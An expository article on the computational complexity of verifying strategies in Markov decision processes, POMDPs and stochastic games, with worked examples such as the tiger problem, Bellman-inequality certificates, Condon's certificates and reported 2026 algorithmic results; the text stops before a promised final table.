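# The complexity of verifying strategies in stochastic and partially observable games

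## Games with chance and hidden states, and what verifying a strategy means

Verifying a strategy means confirming that it performs as well as someone claims. A strategy, or policy, is a rule for choosing a player's next action based on what the player has observed so far. The player may be a person, a robot or a computer program. Outcomes in a stochastic game depend partly on chance, while players in a partially observable game see only signals about the true situation. Other players may help or get in the way.

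How hard it is to verify a strategy depends heavily on which of these complications a model includes. For some models a checker only has to solve a set of linear equations, while for others no algorithm can settle every case. Computational complexity theory, which measures how much time and memory problems require, provides the terms for comparing them. Most of the models are older than that theory and come from the operations research and game theory of the 1950s and 1960s.

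### From one player who sees everything to several who do not

In a Markov decision process (MDP), one player acts in a random environment and always sees its current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward R(s, a). The next state depends only on the present state and action. The player wants a large total reward, either over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or over an endless run. In an endless run, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, which keeps the sum finite.

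Suppose a strategy π looks only at the current state. Its expected discounted reward V(s) from each state then satisfies

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

This gives one linear equation per state. The system has exactly one solution, so anyone with the model and the strategy can compute the strategy's value.

Adding a second player to an MDP gives a stochastic game, a model Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). In *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, each step of play starts in a state i, where one player chooses move k and the other chooses move l. The first player then receives a reward, and the next state is drawn at random. The reward and the probabilities of the next state both depend on i, k and l. If the second player's moves have no effect, the game is an MDP. The value of such a game to a player is the best expected reward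 that the player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does.

A game against nature replaces the opponent's choices with coin tosses. Papadimitriou (1985) studied these games in *Games against nature*. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes a form in which a player and a source of random moves take turns for a limited number of rounds. A referee then declares a win or a loss, and the question is whether the player can win with probability at least 1/2. Such a game is again an MDP, since a random opponent is one more source of chance. The separate name is useful because these games usually come as a short set of rules, with no list of states, which makes a large difference to their complexity.

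Hiding the state produces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). After each action a, the player receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o), which depends on the action and the resulting state s′. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. Hidden states restrict which strategies are possible. As Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) state in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, a strategy must respond in the same way to any two histories that look the same to the player.

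With several players, each receiving separate signals and rewards, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game (POSG). Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, gave an algorithm for POSGs and singled out the case in which all players share the same payoffs, which is the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). The difficulty for these players is that none of them knows what the others have seen.

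### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the POMDP with a player who faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The player can instead listen, which loses 1 point, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In the original version, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and play continues.

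The player cannot know where the tiger is, but can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state given everything observed so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief b′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), summed over all earlier states s.

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Listening does not move the tiger, so here the rule multiplies the current belief in each door by the probability of hearing that sound if the tiger is behind it, then rescales. Starting from even odds, one signal from the left gives a belief in "left" of 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second signal from the left gives 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), or about 0.97. If p is the belief that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) on average.

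| Lead of "left" signals over "right" | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After one signal, the player is 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening the other door still has a negative expected reward because the penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for opening the safe door. If only one action remains, opening a door is better than listening only when the player's belief that the door is safe exceeds 0.90.

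Signals from opposite sides cancel, so the belief depends only on one side's lead over the other. Ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 different sequences of signals but only 11 different beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best strategy for their discounted, endlessly repeating version is to listen until one side leads by two and then open the other door. A machine with five memory states can carry this out, using three to listen and one to open each door, so this is a finite-memory strategy. The memory a player needs depends on the problem's parameters. If signals are right only 65% of the time, the best strategy waits for a lead of five. For some POMDPs, no finite amount of memory is enough for optimal play.

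Many real strategies do not track beliefs. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that an agent built on a language model usually chooses its actions based on a growing text log. The logs "left, left" and "left, right, left, left" justify the same belief about the tiger but may lead the model to different actions. They add a separate module that computes the belief and passes only the belief to the model. This improved the agent's returns on the tiger problem and on a simulated network attack. They also prove that the combined system's strategy depends only on the belief. Such a strategy can still choose a bad action for a given belief, so the proof does not remove the need to check the agent's returns.

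*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) describes a two-player version of the example in which the players hear independent signals. When both listen, they both hear the correct side with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, and they hear opposite sides about a quarter of the time. They earn 20 if they open the safe door together, but only 9 if one opens it while the other listens. Each player therefore has to reason about both where the tiger is and what the other player has probably heard.

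### Four tasks

People use the word "verification" loosely for several different jobs:

- deciding whether any strategy reaches a stated threshold;
- checking whether a supplied strategy reaches it;
- checking whether a supplied strategy is optimal;
- proving that no strategy reaches it.

A single round of the tiger problem is small enough that we can work through all of them. The round ends when a door opens, and there is no discount.

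Verifying the strategy "wait for a lead of two" against a threshold of 3 means calculating its expected total reward, without considering any other strategy. Each pair of signals agrees with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, in which case the player opens a door; otherwise the signals cancel and the player starts again. The player therefore listens 2 / 0.745 ≈ 2.7 times on average, losing 1 each time, and then gains an average of about 6.7 from opening a door. The expected total is about 4.0, so the strategy meets a threshold of 3 but would not meet a threshold of 5.

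A strategy is optimal only if no other strategy does better, and the lead-of-two rule fails that test in this round. Waiting for a lead of three takes about 4.2 listens on average, but opening then earns 9.4, for a total of about 5.2. Waiting for a lead of four lowers the total to about 4.2. The lead-of-two rule is best in the endless, discounted version because each extra listen there also delays all the later rewards. The best strategy also depends on the horizon. For the repeating game with a fixed end and no discount, Kaelbling and colleagues found that a player with two or three steps left should listen, whatever the belief. A certificate of optimality therefore has to state the objective exactly.

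Anyone can confirm that some strategy earns at least 5 by computing the value of the lead-of-three rule. Finding that rule may take a search, though, and the search space grows very fast. A plan for t steps of the tiger problem is a tree that branches on each signal and has an action at each of its 2^t − 1 nodes. With three actions, there are about 14 million such trees for four steps.

For a threshold of 6 the answer is no, and proving it requires a bound on all strategies at once, which no single strategy can provide. One way is to write down an upper bound for each lead: about 5.2 at a lead of zero, 6.2 at one, 7.8 at two, and the reward for opening a door from three onwards. The checker confirms that each bound is at least as large as both the reward for opening a door at that point and the result of listening once more, which is −1 plus the average of the bounds that could come next.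 From a lead of three onwards, the comparison with listening holds because opening earns at least 9.4, while listening costs 1 and no outcome is worth more than 10. If every comparison holds, no strategy that starts at even odds has an expected reward above about 5.2.

These bounds also complete the proof that the lead-of-three rule is optimal. Such a proof must show that the strategy earns a certain amount and that no other strategy earns more. The second part is easy in the tiger problem because a handful of numbers covers every belief that matters, which is not true of most POMDPs.

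### Complexity classes and the checks they provide

Complexity theory works mainly with yes-or-no questions. To turn an optimisation problem into one, researchers fix a threshold and ask whether some strategy achieves at least that value, which is called the threshold problem. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues note in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best strategy is at least as hard as solving the threshold problem. A complexity class is the set of problems that an algorithm can solve within a given limit on time or memory, where the limit grows with the length n of the input. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and "exponential" means bounded by 2 raised to such a power.

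The table pairs each class with the help a polynomial-time checker can get from an untrusted source. A certificate is a string that lets such a checker confirm a claim. In an interactive proof, the checker (the verifier) sends the source (the prover) a series of partly random questions and accepts a false claim with only small probability.

| Class | Problems in the class | Help available to the checker |
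|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves them in polynomial time | None needed |
| NP | Every yes-instance has a certificate of polynomial length | A certificate for "yes" |
| coNP | Every no-instance has a certificate of polynomial length | A certificate for "no" |
| PSPACE | An algorithm solves them in polynomial memory, however long it takes | An interactive proof of either answer |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm solves them in exponential time | An interactive proof with one prover for every problem in the class only if EXPTIME equals PSPACE |
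| NEXP | Every yes-instance has a certificate of up to exponential length, which takes exponential time to check | Questions to several provers who cannot communicate |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers every instance correctly | For some of these problems, a finite certificate for "yes" with no limit on its length |

The entry for PSPACE rests on a theorem of Lund, Shamir and others that interactive proofs cover exactly that class.

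P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, PSPACE in EXPTIME, and EXPTIME in NEXP. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXPTIME, and therefore from NEXP. They widely believe, but have not proved, that P, NP and PSPACE differ from one another, so many statements about verification include a condition such as "unless NP equals PSPACE".

If a problem belongs to a complexity class, it has the kind of algorithm or check that defines the class. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it while preserving the yes-or-no answers. Such a translation is called a reduction. A fast algorithm for the hard problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. A problem that is both in a class and hard for it is called complete for that class, and is among the hardest problems in it.

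*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the complexity of choosing an optimal strategy depends on what the player can see. The problem is P-complete when the player sees the state, PSPACE-complete when the player gets partial signals, and NP-complete when the player gets no signals. Removing the signals lowers the complexity because a player who observes nothing can only follow a fixed list of actions, one per step, and that list is a short certificate. A player with signals needs a plan for every sequence of signals, and the full plan can be exponentially long. Bernstein and colleagues place the Dec-POMDP in NEXP for a similar reason. A machine can guess a full plan for each player and evaluate the combination, but writing down the plans alone may take exponential time.

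The contrast is starker when the number of steps is unlimited. Chatterjee and Doyen consider the problem of deciding whether a player can reach a target with probability at least 1/2. If two opposing players both see the state, the problem is in both NP and coNP, so either answer has a short certificate. The problem becomes undecidable when there is a single player who sees only signals.

These are all worst-case results. PSPACE-hardness means that, under the usual assumptions, no efficient method works for every POMDP. There can still be a short proof about a particular POMDP, such as the table of bounds for the tiger.

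### Listed and succinct models

Complexity theory measures time against the length of the input, so an environment's classification depends on how it is written down. The algorithms that put MDPs in P take as input a list of all the states and a table of all the transitions. Few environments of practical interest come in that form. To describe a building with thirty doors, a designer would use thirty variables, each "open" or "closed", and rules for how actions change them. The description fits on a page, but the building has 2^30 states, more than a billion. Boutilier and Poole (1996) remark in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes* that with so many states, even specifying the model state by state is a problem.

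In a game that Papadimitriou studied, the input is a logical formula with, say, 50 variables. The player sets the first variable to true or false, a coin sets the second, the player sets the third, and so on. The player wins if the finished assignment makes the formula true. If the whole game were written out as a tree, it could be solved by working backwards from the end, averaging the chances of winning at each coin flip and taking the larger chance at each of the player's moves. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree, which is exponential in the number of variables. With 50 variables the tree has 2^50 endpoints, about a million billion, even though the formula may be only a few lines long. A polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist, because Papadimitriou proved that solving the game from the formula is PSPACE-complete.

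Size alone does not make a succinct model hard. Thirty single rounds of the tiger problem, played one after another with thirty separate tigers, also have more than a billion possible arrangements. But the rounds do not affect one another, so the best total is thirty times the best result for one round. In the difficult cases, the variables interact, so that a choice about one matters for many others much later. In *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling make the related observation that MDPs in general are efficiently solvable in theory, but large ones still call for better practical algorithms.

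The same reasoning explains why hidden states make problems hard even when the list of states is short. A player who tracks beliefs always knows the current belief, and so is in effect playing an MDP whose states are the beliefs. A POMDP with two signals can lead to as many as 2^t different beliefs after t steps, so even when it is written out state by state, it is a succinct description of a much bigger MDP. In the tiger problem most of those beliefs coincide, so ten signals lead to only 11 different ones.

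## Short certificates when every player sees the state

The table of bounds for the tiger problem is an example of a general method. If the player sees the state and the model lists every state, one number per state is enough to prove that no strategy does better than claimed. If there is an opponent, the proof must also include a strategy, but it is still short. When the players move simultaneously, the numbers in the proof can become too long to write out, and researchers found a way to avoid this only in November 2026.

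### Bounds for a single player

Suppose someone supplies a number U(s) for every state s of a discounted MDP and claims that no strategy starting from s earns more than U(s) on average. A checker can test the claim with one inequality for every state s and action a:

U(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · U(s′), summed over all next states s′.

These are the Bellman inequalities, and they prove the claim as follows. Under any strategy starting from s, U(s) is at least the first reward plus γ times the average of U at the next state. Applying the inequality again at that state shows that U(s) is at least the first two discounted rewards plus γ² times the average of U two steps on. After t steps, the leftover term is γ^t times an average of U. This term shrinks to zero as t grows, so U(s) is at least the strategy's total expected reward. The argument works however the strategy picks its actions,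 so the bound also covers strategies that remember the past or choose actions at random.

An MDP with 1,000 states and 10 actions needs 10,000 of these comparisons. If some inequalities fail by at most δ, raising every entry of U by δ / (1 − γ) makes them all hold. This loosens the bound by 20δ when γ is 0.95, and by more as γ approaches 1. Reversing the inequality gives lower bounds. If L(s) ≤ R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · L(s′) at every state s, then the strategy π earns at least L(s) from s.

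Finding the best upper bounds is a linear program, a problem of minimising or maximising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Here we minimise the sum of all the U(s). The true values satisfy every inequality and no valid bound lies below them, so they are the solution. Ye (2023) traces this formulation to 1960 work by de Ghellinck, D'Epenoux and Manne. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimum. In this dual, the variable x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the player takes action a in state s, so a solution describes a strategy. Because the two optima are equal, every discounted MDP has a strategy whose values equal a vector of upper bounds, and these bounds certify that the strategy is optimal.

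Linear programs have had polynomial-time algorithms since Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979, but these perform more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the input have more digits. In November 2026 OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Huiberts counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The result also applies to MDPs through the 1960 formulation, however close γ is to 1.

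### Condon's certificates for two players

Condon showed in *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) that short certificates still exist when an opponent is added. A simple stochastic game is played on a directed graph with a token on one vertex. One player, Max, moves the token from some vertices, the opponent, Min, moves it from others, and a fair coin flip determines the move at the rest. Max wins if the token reaches a winning sink and loses if it reaches a losing sink or play never ends. The question is whether Max wins with probability greater than 1/2 when both players play optimally.

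The argument relies on each player having an optimal strategy that needs neither memory nor randomness. Such a strategy is a list with one move for each vertex the player controls, so it is no longer than the description of the game.

To prove that the answer is yes, the source supplies a list for Max. The checker deletes all of Max's other moves from the graph, which leaves an MDP in which only Min has choices. It then uses linear programming to compute the lowest probability of winning that Min can force on Max, and accepts if this is above 1/2. To prove that the answer is no, the source supplies a list for Min, and the checker computes the highest probability of winning that Max can achieve against it and accepts if this is at most 1/2. The threshold problem is therefore in both NP and coNP. It is very unlikely to be NP-complete, because that would imply that NP equals coNP.

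A game with four vertices and two sinks shows both certificates at work.

| Vertex | Who decides | Where the token can go | Value for Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | fair coin | winning sink or losing sink | 1/2 |
| r | fair coin | a or winning sink | 3/4 |
| m | Min | c or r | 1/2 |
| a | Max | c or m | 1/2 |

Max's certificate is "at a, move to c". If Max plays this move, a is worth 1/2 and r is worth (1/2 + 1) / 2 = 3/4, so Min's better option at m is c, worth 1/2. Max therefore wins with probability at least 1/2 from a and m, and at least 3/4 from r. Min's certificate is "at m, move to c". This fixes the value of m at 1/2, so Max gets 1/2 at a from either option, and r is again worth 3/4. The lower and upper bounds agree at every vertex, which proves the values in the table. Max's certificate also proves that the answer to Condon's question is "yes" when play starts at r, and Min's proves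 that it is "no" when play starts at a or m.

The checker detects bad strategies. Suppose the source had claimed that Min should move from m to r. Max could reply by always moving from a to m, and the token would circle through m, r and a until the coin at r sent it to the winning sink. Max would win with probability 1. The checker would find this reply when it solved Max's MDP, so the strategy would prove no upper bound below 1.

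If a game has loops, a checker that uses Bellman inequalities without a discount can accept a false bound. For example, if Max were also allowed to stay at a, the false lower bound "a is worth 1" would pass the test for that move, which only requires 1 ≤ 1, even though a player who stays there forever never wins. This problem does not arise in the four-vertex game, because every loop passes through r, where play ends half the time. For other games, researchers add a discount so close to 1 that it does not affect the answer.

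All of this assumes that the input lists the vertices. In a succinct model, even evaluating a fixed strategy can be expensive.

### Finding the strategies

Condon's certificates are easy to check, but a game in which Max has 100 vertices with two moves each has 2^100 possible lists. For more than thirty years nobody had a polynomial-time method for finding a good one. As late as July 2026 the best general bounds were subexponential, which is still far from polynomial. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) tightened the bound for one of the randomised methods.

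That changed in October. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes quasipolynomial algorithms for several families of games. One of them, in a preprint dated 5 October, handles stochastic mean-payoff games, in which Max wants the largest long-run average reward. Simple stochastic games are the special case in which the winning sink pays 1 at every step forever and everything else pays 0. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives the algorithm's running time as 2^O((log L)²) for an input of length L. Ignoring constants, an input of 1,000 bits takes about 10^30 steps, compared with about 10^301 for an algorithm that takes 2^L steps.

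At about the same time, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reached a quasipolynomial bound for simple stochastic games by a different method. Given a vector of guesses for the values of all vertices, one can replace each guess with the discounted maximum, minimum or average of its neighbours' guesses. The true values are the only vector that this step leaves unchanged. The step is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two vectors, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, by at least a fixed factor. Repeating it therefore converges to the true values, but this can take exponentially many rounds when the factor is very close to 1.

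Soleymani and Farina instead keep a cube that contains the true values and shorten every side by an eighth in each round. For each coordinate, the algorithm must decide which of two opposite faces it can safely move inwards. To do this, it solves problems with half as many coordinates and combines many weak answers by majority vote. This method works for every contraction of this type, whereas OpenAI's algorithms use the structure of games. Because the two methods are so different, there is good reason to accept that the problem can be solved in quasipolynomial time.

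Lu and colleagues prove a polynomial bound when the number k of random vertices is fixed. Their algorithm replaces one random vertex with an endpoint of unknown value x and runs the solver for k − 1 random vertices with x left as a symbol. Whenever that solver must compare x with a number y, the algorithm solves the smaller game with x set to y and computes the average that the original random vertex would receive from its neighbours. If this average is higher than y, the true x is too. Removing each vertex roughly squares the running time, which gives a total of N^O(2^k) operations for a game of size N. With k = 0 this is a polynomial algorithm for deterministic mean-payoff games, whose existence had been a well-known open problem.

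The exponent doubles with each random vertex, so the theorem gives no polynomial bound for simple stochastic games in general. But its proof includes a much more general lemma, which adapts a construction from OpenAI's linear-programming preprint. For any map that never increases the largest coordinate difference, the lemma gives an algorithm that finds an approximate fixed point in time polynomial in the number of coordinates and digits of accuracy. Soleymani and Farina had pointed out that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games.

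Together, the two papers imply that simple stochastic games are in P, though neither states this. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) still describes the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm as a major open problem. Such an algorithm now appears to exist, but this depends on that one lemma being correct.

A checker could then, in principle, solve the game without a certificate, but certificates would still save a great deal of work in practice. The bound on the number of queries made by the lemma's search procedure grows like d^60, where d is the number of coordinates, or 10^60 for a game with ten vertices. A computer can check a pair of strategies for such a game in a fraction of a second.

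People who solve these games in practice often use policy iteration, which starts from an arbitrary strategy and keeps switching to better moves. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) helps explain why it works so well by showing that a variant takes polynomial time on average when random noise slightly perturbs the rewards of a deterministic game. An earlier lower bound rules out the same guarantee for policy iteration on MDPs. Linear programming solves MDPs efficiently, so this bound reflects a weakness of policy iteration rather than the difficulty of the problem.

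### Values without strategies

In a discounted game, anyone who knows the values can quickly find an optimal strategy. At each vertex, the best move is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next value (or the lowest, for Min). Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, proved that finding optimal strategies from the values of a mean-payoff game is as hard as solving the game, even without randomness.

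A game with two vertices shows the difficulty. At y, Max can stay or move to z, both for a reward of 0. At z, Min must return the token to y but can choose whether Max's reward is 0 or −2. Both vertices have value 0, because Max can stay at y forever and a single reward of −2 doesn't change an infinite average. The values therefore don't show whether Max should stay or move. But if Max keeps moving to z and Min keeps choosing −2, Max receives −2 every two steps, an average of −1.

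Knowing an optimal strategy for Min is not enough either, because a best reply to it may not be optimal for Max. Always returning the token free of charge is optimal for Min, since Max cannot average more than 0 against it. Moving to z is one of Max's best replies to that strategy, but it is a poor choice if Min charges.

This small game is easy to solve by inspection, but Dorfman and Zwick prove that, in general, finding optimal strategies for a mean-payoff game whose values are known is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. The same is true of finding one player's optimal strategy when the other's is known. The proof starts with an arbitrary game and builds another in which every vertex has the same value, equal to the highest value in the original. It then builds a game with the opposite value at every vertex and combines the two into a game whose values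 are their average, 0. Because the combined game's values are known before the original is solved, a method that finds optimal strategies from values can be applied to it. Repeated calls to such a method, with parts of the game removed along the way, solve the original.

Recovery is easy given a second number for each vertex, its bias, which measures the lasting advantage or disadvantage of starting there, apart from the long-run average. In the example, the bias of z is 2 lower than that of y, so Max should stay. Values and biases together form a certificate that a checker can confirm with one comparison per move. A pair of strategies, one for each player, is also a certificate, even without biases. The checker computes the best reply to each strategy, which is a one-player problem, and confirms that neither player can gain by switching.

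When Dorfman and Zwick wrote, mean-payoff games had no known polynomial algorithm. The theorem of Lu and colleagues provides one for the deterministic case, so strategy recovery is now polynomial too. The equivalence still means that knowing the values reduces the work by at most a polynomial factor, so there is good reason for a certificate to include strategies or biases.

### Simultaneous moves

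In Shapley's original model, both players choose at the same time. Optimal play may then require randomness, and the value may be irrational even when every number in the rules is a fraction. For example, suppose Max and Min each secretly choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, Max wins, and if their choices differ, Max loses. If both choose tails, they flip a fair coin to decide whether Max wins at once or they play again.

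Let v be the value and p the probability that Max chooses heads. If Min chooses heads, Max wins with probability p. If Min chooses tails, Max wins with probability (1 − p)(1 + v)/2. At the optimal p, both probabilities equal v, so p = v and v = (1 − v)(1 + v)/2. This gives v² + 2v − 1 = 0, so v = √2 − 1, or about 0.4142. Since p is irrational, no finite decimal describes Max's optimal strategy exactly.

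Rounded strategies still certify an interval containing the value. If Max chooses heads with probability 0.41, the proposed lower bound is 0.41. The checker confirms that Max gets 0.41 when Min chooses heads and 0.59 × (1 + 0.41)/2, or about 0.416, when Min chooses tails, both of which are at least 0.41. If Min chooses heads with probability 0.42, the proposed upper bound is 0.42, and Max's two options give 0.42 and about 0.412, neither of which exceeds 0.42. So the value lies between 0.41 and 0.42, and using more digits would narrow the interval.

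Larger games are more difficult because near-optimal strategies may need probabilities as small as 2^(−2^n), which take about 2^n binary digits to write out. Asadi and Chatterjee describe how this slowed progress. A 2004 proof that approximate threshold questions are in NP and coNP turned out to be wrong. In 2013 Frederiksen and Miltersen showed how to write the strategies compactly by storing exponents instead of digits, but checking that a strategy was near-optimal still required solving an NP problem.

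The certificates of November 2026 remove that requirement. They contain a strategy for each player, and lower and upper bounds for the MDP that remains when that strategy is fixed. The checker checks that the bounds are close together and applies the Bellman inequalities once for every state and action. To keep the arithmetic exact, Asadi and Chatterjee write every number as a sum of a few signed powers of two. For instance, 2^(−1) − 2^(−2^n) has exponentially many digits but only two terms in this notation.

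The hardest part was proving that suitable bounds that are short enough always exist. The true values satisfy the inequalities, but they may not be exactly expressible in this notation. Rounding each one separately can break an inequality, because different values may be almost equal. Instead, Asadi and Chatterjee apply a single increasing, convex function that lies just below the line y = x to all the values. Applying a convex function to an average gives at most the average of the function's values, so the lower-bound inequalities still hold. A matching concave function gives the upper bounds.

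The result covers two-player games with opposed interests and a finite set of states that both players can see. The objective may be reaching a target, a long-run average reward, or a discounted reward with a discount factor extremely close to 1. For any error ε, written in binary, polynomial-length certificates exist for approximating the value to within ε. If the value is either at least α + ε or at most α − ε, such certificates can also show which, so this version of the threshold problem is in both NP and coNP.

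The certificates do not settle the exact question of whether the value is at least α. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that this question is at least as hard as deciding whether a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications starting from 0 and 1 ends in a positive integer. Repeated squaring can make such integers exponentially long, and no known NP certificate covers every case. The question remains this hard even when α is 1/2, each player has two actions, and the only randomness comes from the players' choices. Asadi and Chatterjee also show that it is in PSPACE by expressing each answer as the existence of real numbers that satisfy a system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

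These certificates are still useful despite the fixed-point lemma of Lu and colleagues. The proof for target and long-run average objectives replaces the original game with a discounted one whose discount factor can be as close to 1 as 1 − 2^(−2^B), with B polynomial in the input size. The fixed-point method would then need accuracy to exponentially many digits. For long-run averages, the certificate proves the approximate value of the original game but may not contain a strategy that achieves it, because near-optimal play can require infinite memory and the certificate's strategies are memoryless ones for the discounted game.

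## Checking a strategy that is handed over

Condon's certificates work because a checker who receives a strategy can quickly calculate its value. The calculation is still fast when the player cannot see the state, as long as the model lists its states and the strategy needs little memory. But in a succinct model, evaluating even a single-action strategy can be NP-hard.

### A strategy and its environment as one Markov chain

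Suppose a strategy runs on a machine with a few memory states, as the lead-of-two rule for the tiger problem does. At each step the environment is in some state s and the machine in some memory state m. The machine determines the action a, the model gives the probabilities of the next state and signal, and the signal determines the machine's next memory state. The pairs (s, m) therefore form a Markov chain, a random process in which nobody has any choices left. Their values satisfy one linear equation per pair:

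V(s, m) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · O(s′, a, o) · V(s′, m′), where the sum is over all next states s′ and signals o, and m′ is the memory state that follows m after signal o.

The tiger has two possible positions and the machine has five memory states, which makes ten equations. The two doors are interchangeable, so three are enough. Let V be the value when neither side leads, A the value when the tiger's true side leads by one, and B the value when the wrong side leads by one. With a discount factor of 0.75,

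V = −1 + 0.75 · (0.85A + 0.15B)

A = −1 + 0.75 · (0.85 · (10 + 0.75V) + 0.15V)

B = −1 + 0.75 · (0.85V + 0.15 · (−100 + 0.75V))

The solution is V ≈ 1.93, A ≈ 6.52 and B ≈ −10.85. The player cannot tell whether A or B applies, but the checker computes both and weights them by their probabilities. The calculation does not use beliefs, so hiding the state from the player adds no computation.

A model with 1,000 states and a machine with five memory states give 5,000 equations. Gaussian elimination solves N equations in about N³ operations. The matrix multiplication algorithm in the *OpenAI Math Collection* lowers the exponent to about 9/4 in theory. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) shows more precisely that evaluating a finite-memory strategy, which it calls a plan, is complete for PL, a class inside P whose problems have very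 fast parallel algorithms.

Deciding whether a good small plan exists is harder, even if the model lists its states and the player sees them. Littman and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete by translating logical formulas into environments. The environment picks one clause of the formula at random, and the plan then sets each variable to true or false in turn. The player wins if these settings satisfy the chosen clause. A player who could react to the clause would win easily, but a plan with only one step per variable cannot. It wins with probability 1 only if its settings satisfy every clause, so finding such a plan solves the formula. The problem is hard because the plan's size is limited. If the plan may have as many steps as the environment has states or actions, linear programming finds the best one in polynomial time.

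### Why succinct models make evaluation a counting problem

Littman and colleagues illustrate succinct models with a sand castle example. Two true-or-false variables record whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not. A failed attempt to build the castle destroys an existing moat half the time.

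Under the plan "dig, dig, build", a moat is in place with probability 3/4 when building starts, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 0.4375. A branching plan that digs until a moat appears, but at most three times, succeeds with probability about 0.469 and uses fewer actions on average. To evaluate either plan, the checker keeps a probability for each of the four states and updates it after every action. With 50 variables, it would have to update 2^50 probabilities.

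To show that a shortcut is unlikely, Littman and colleagues construct an environment with one action, which sets n variables by fair coin flips and then tests whether they satisfy a given formula. The probability of success is the fraction of the 2^n assignments that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether this one-action plan succeeds with probability above 1/2 is therefore the same as deciding whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, a problem known as Majsat.

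Majsat is complete for the class PP, or probabilistic polynomial time. A problem is in PP if some randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers "yes" with probability above 1/2 on exactly the yes-instances. Evaluating a plan without loops is in PP because an algorithm can simulate one run and answer "yes" if it succeeds, with an adjustment for thresholds other than 1/2. The definition sets no minimum margin above 1/2, so an algorithm may answer "yes" with probability 1/2 + 2^(−50) on one input and exactly 1/2 on another, and no practical number of repetitions will tell the two apart.

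PP contains both NP and coNP, so if every true claim about a plan's value had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP. The plan itself is therefore not enough to convince a polynomial-time checker, and probably no other single document is either. The sum-check protocol can establish the exact count through an exchange with an untrusted prover.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI and Anthropic proved in November 2026 that VP differs from VNP, which means that counting is hard in a restricted setting. VP consists of the families of polynomials that a short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP also allows a sum over exponentially many true-or-false assignments, and a plan's value is this kind of sum. The theorem does not prove that PP problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, because a computer can do more with numbers than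 add and multiply them.

To decide whether a good short plan exists, an algorithm can guess a plan and then evaluate it. The corresponding class is NP^PP, which contains the problems that an NP machine can solve if it can call a subroutine that answers any PP question in one step. Littman and colleagues introduced its standard complete problem, which is to decide whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables satisfy it. The first k variables represent the plan, and the coin flips that set the rest represent the environment. NP^PP lies within PSPACE.

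### Checking compared with finding

Each problem in the table below is complete for the class shown. "Evaluate" means deciding whether a given plan succeeds with probability above a threshold, and "exists" means deciding whether some plan of that type and limited size does. In the last two rows, the plan can be any size.

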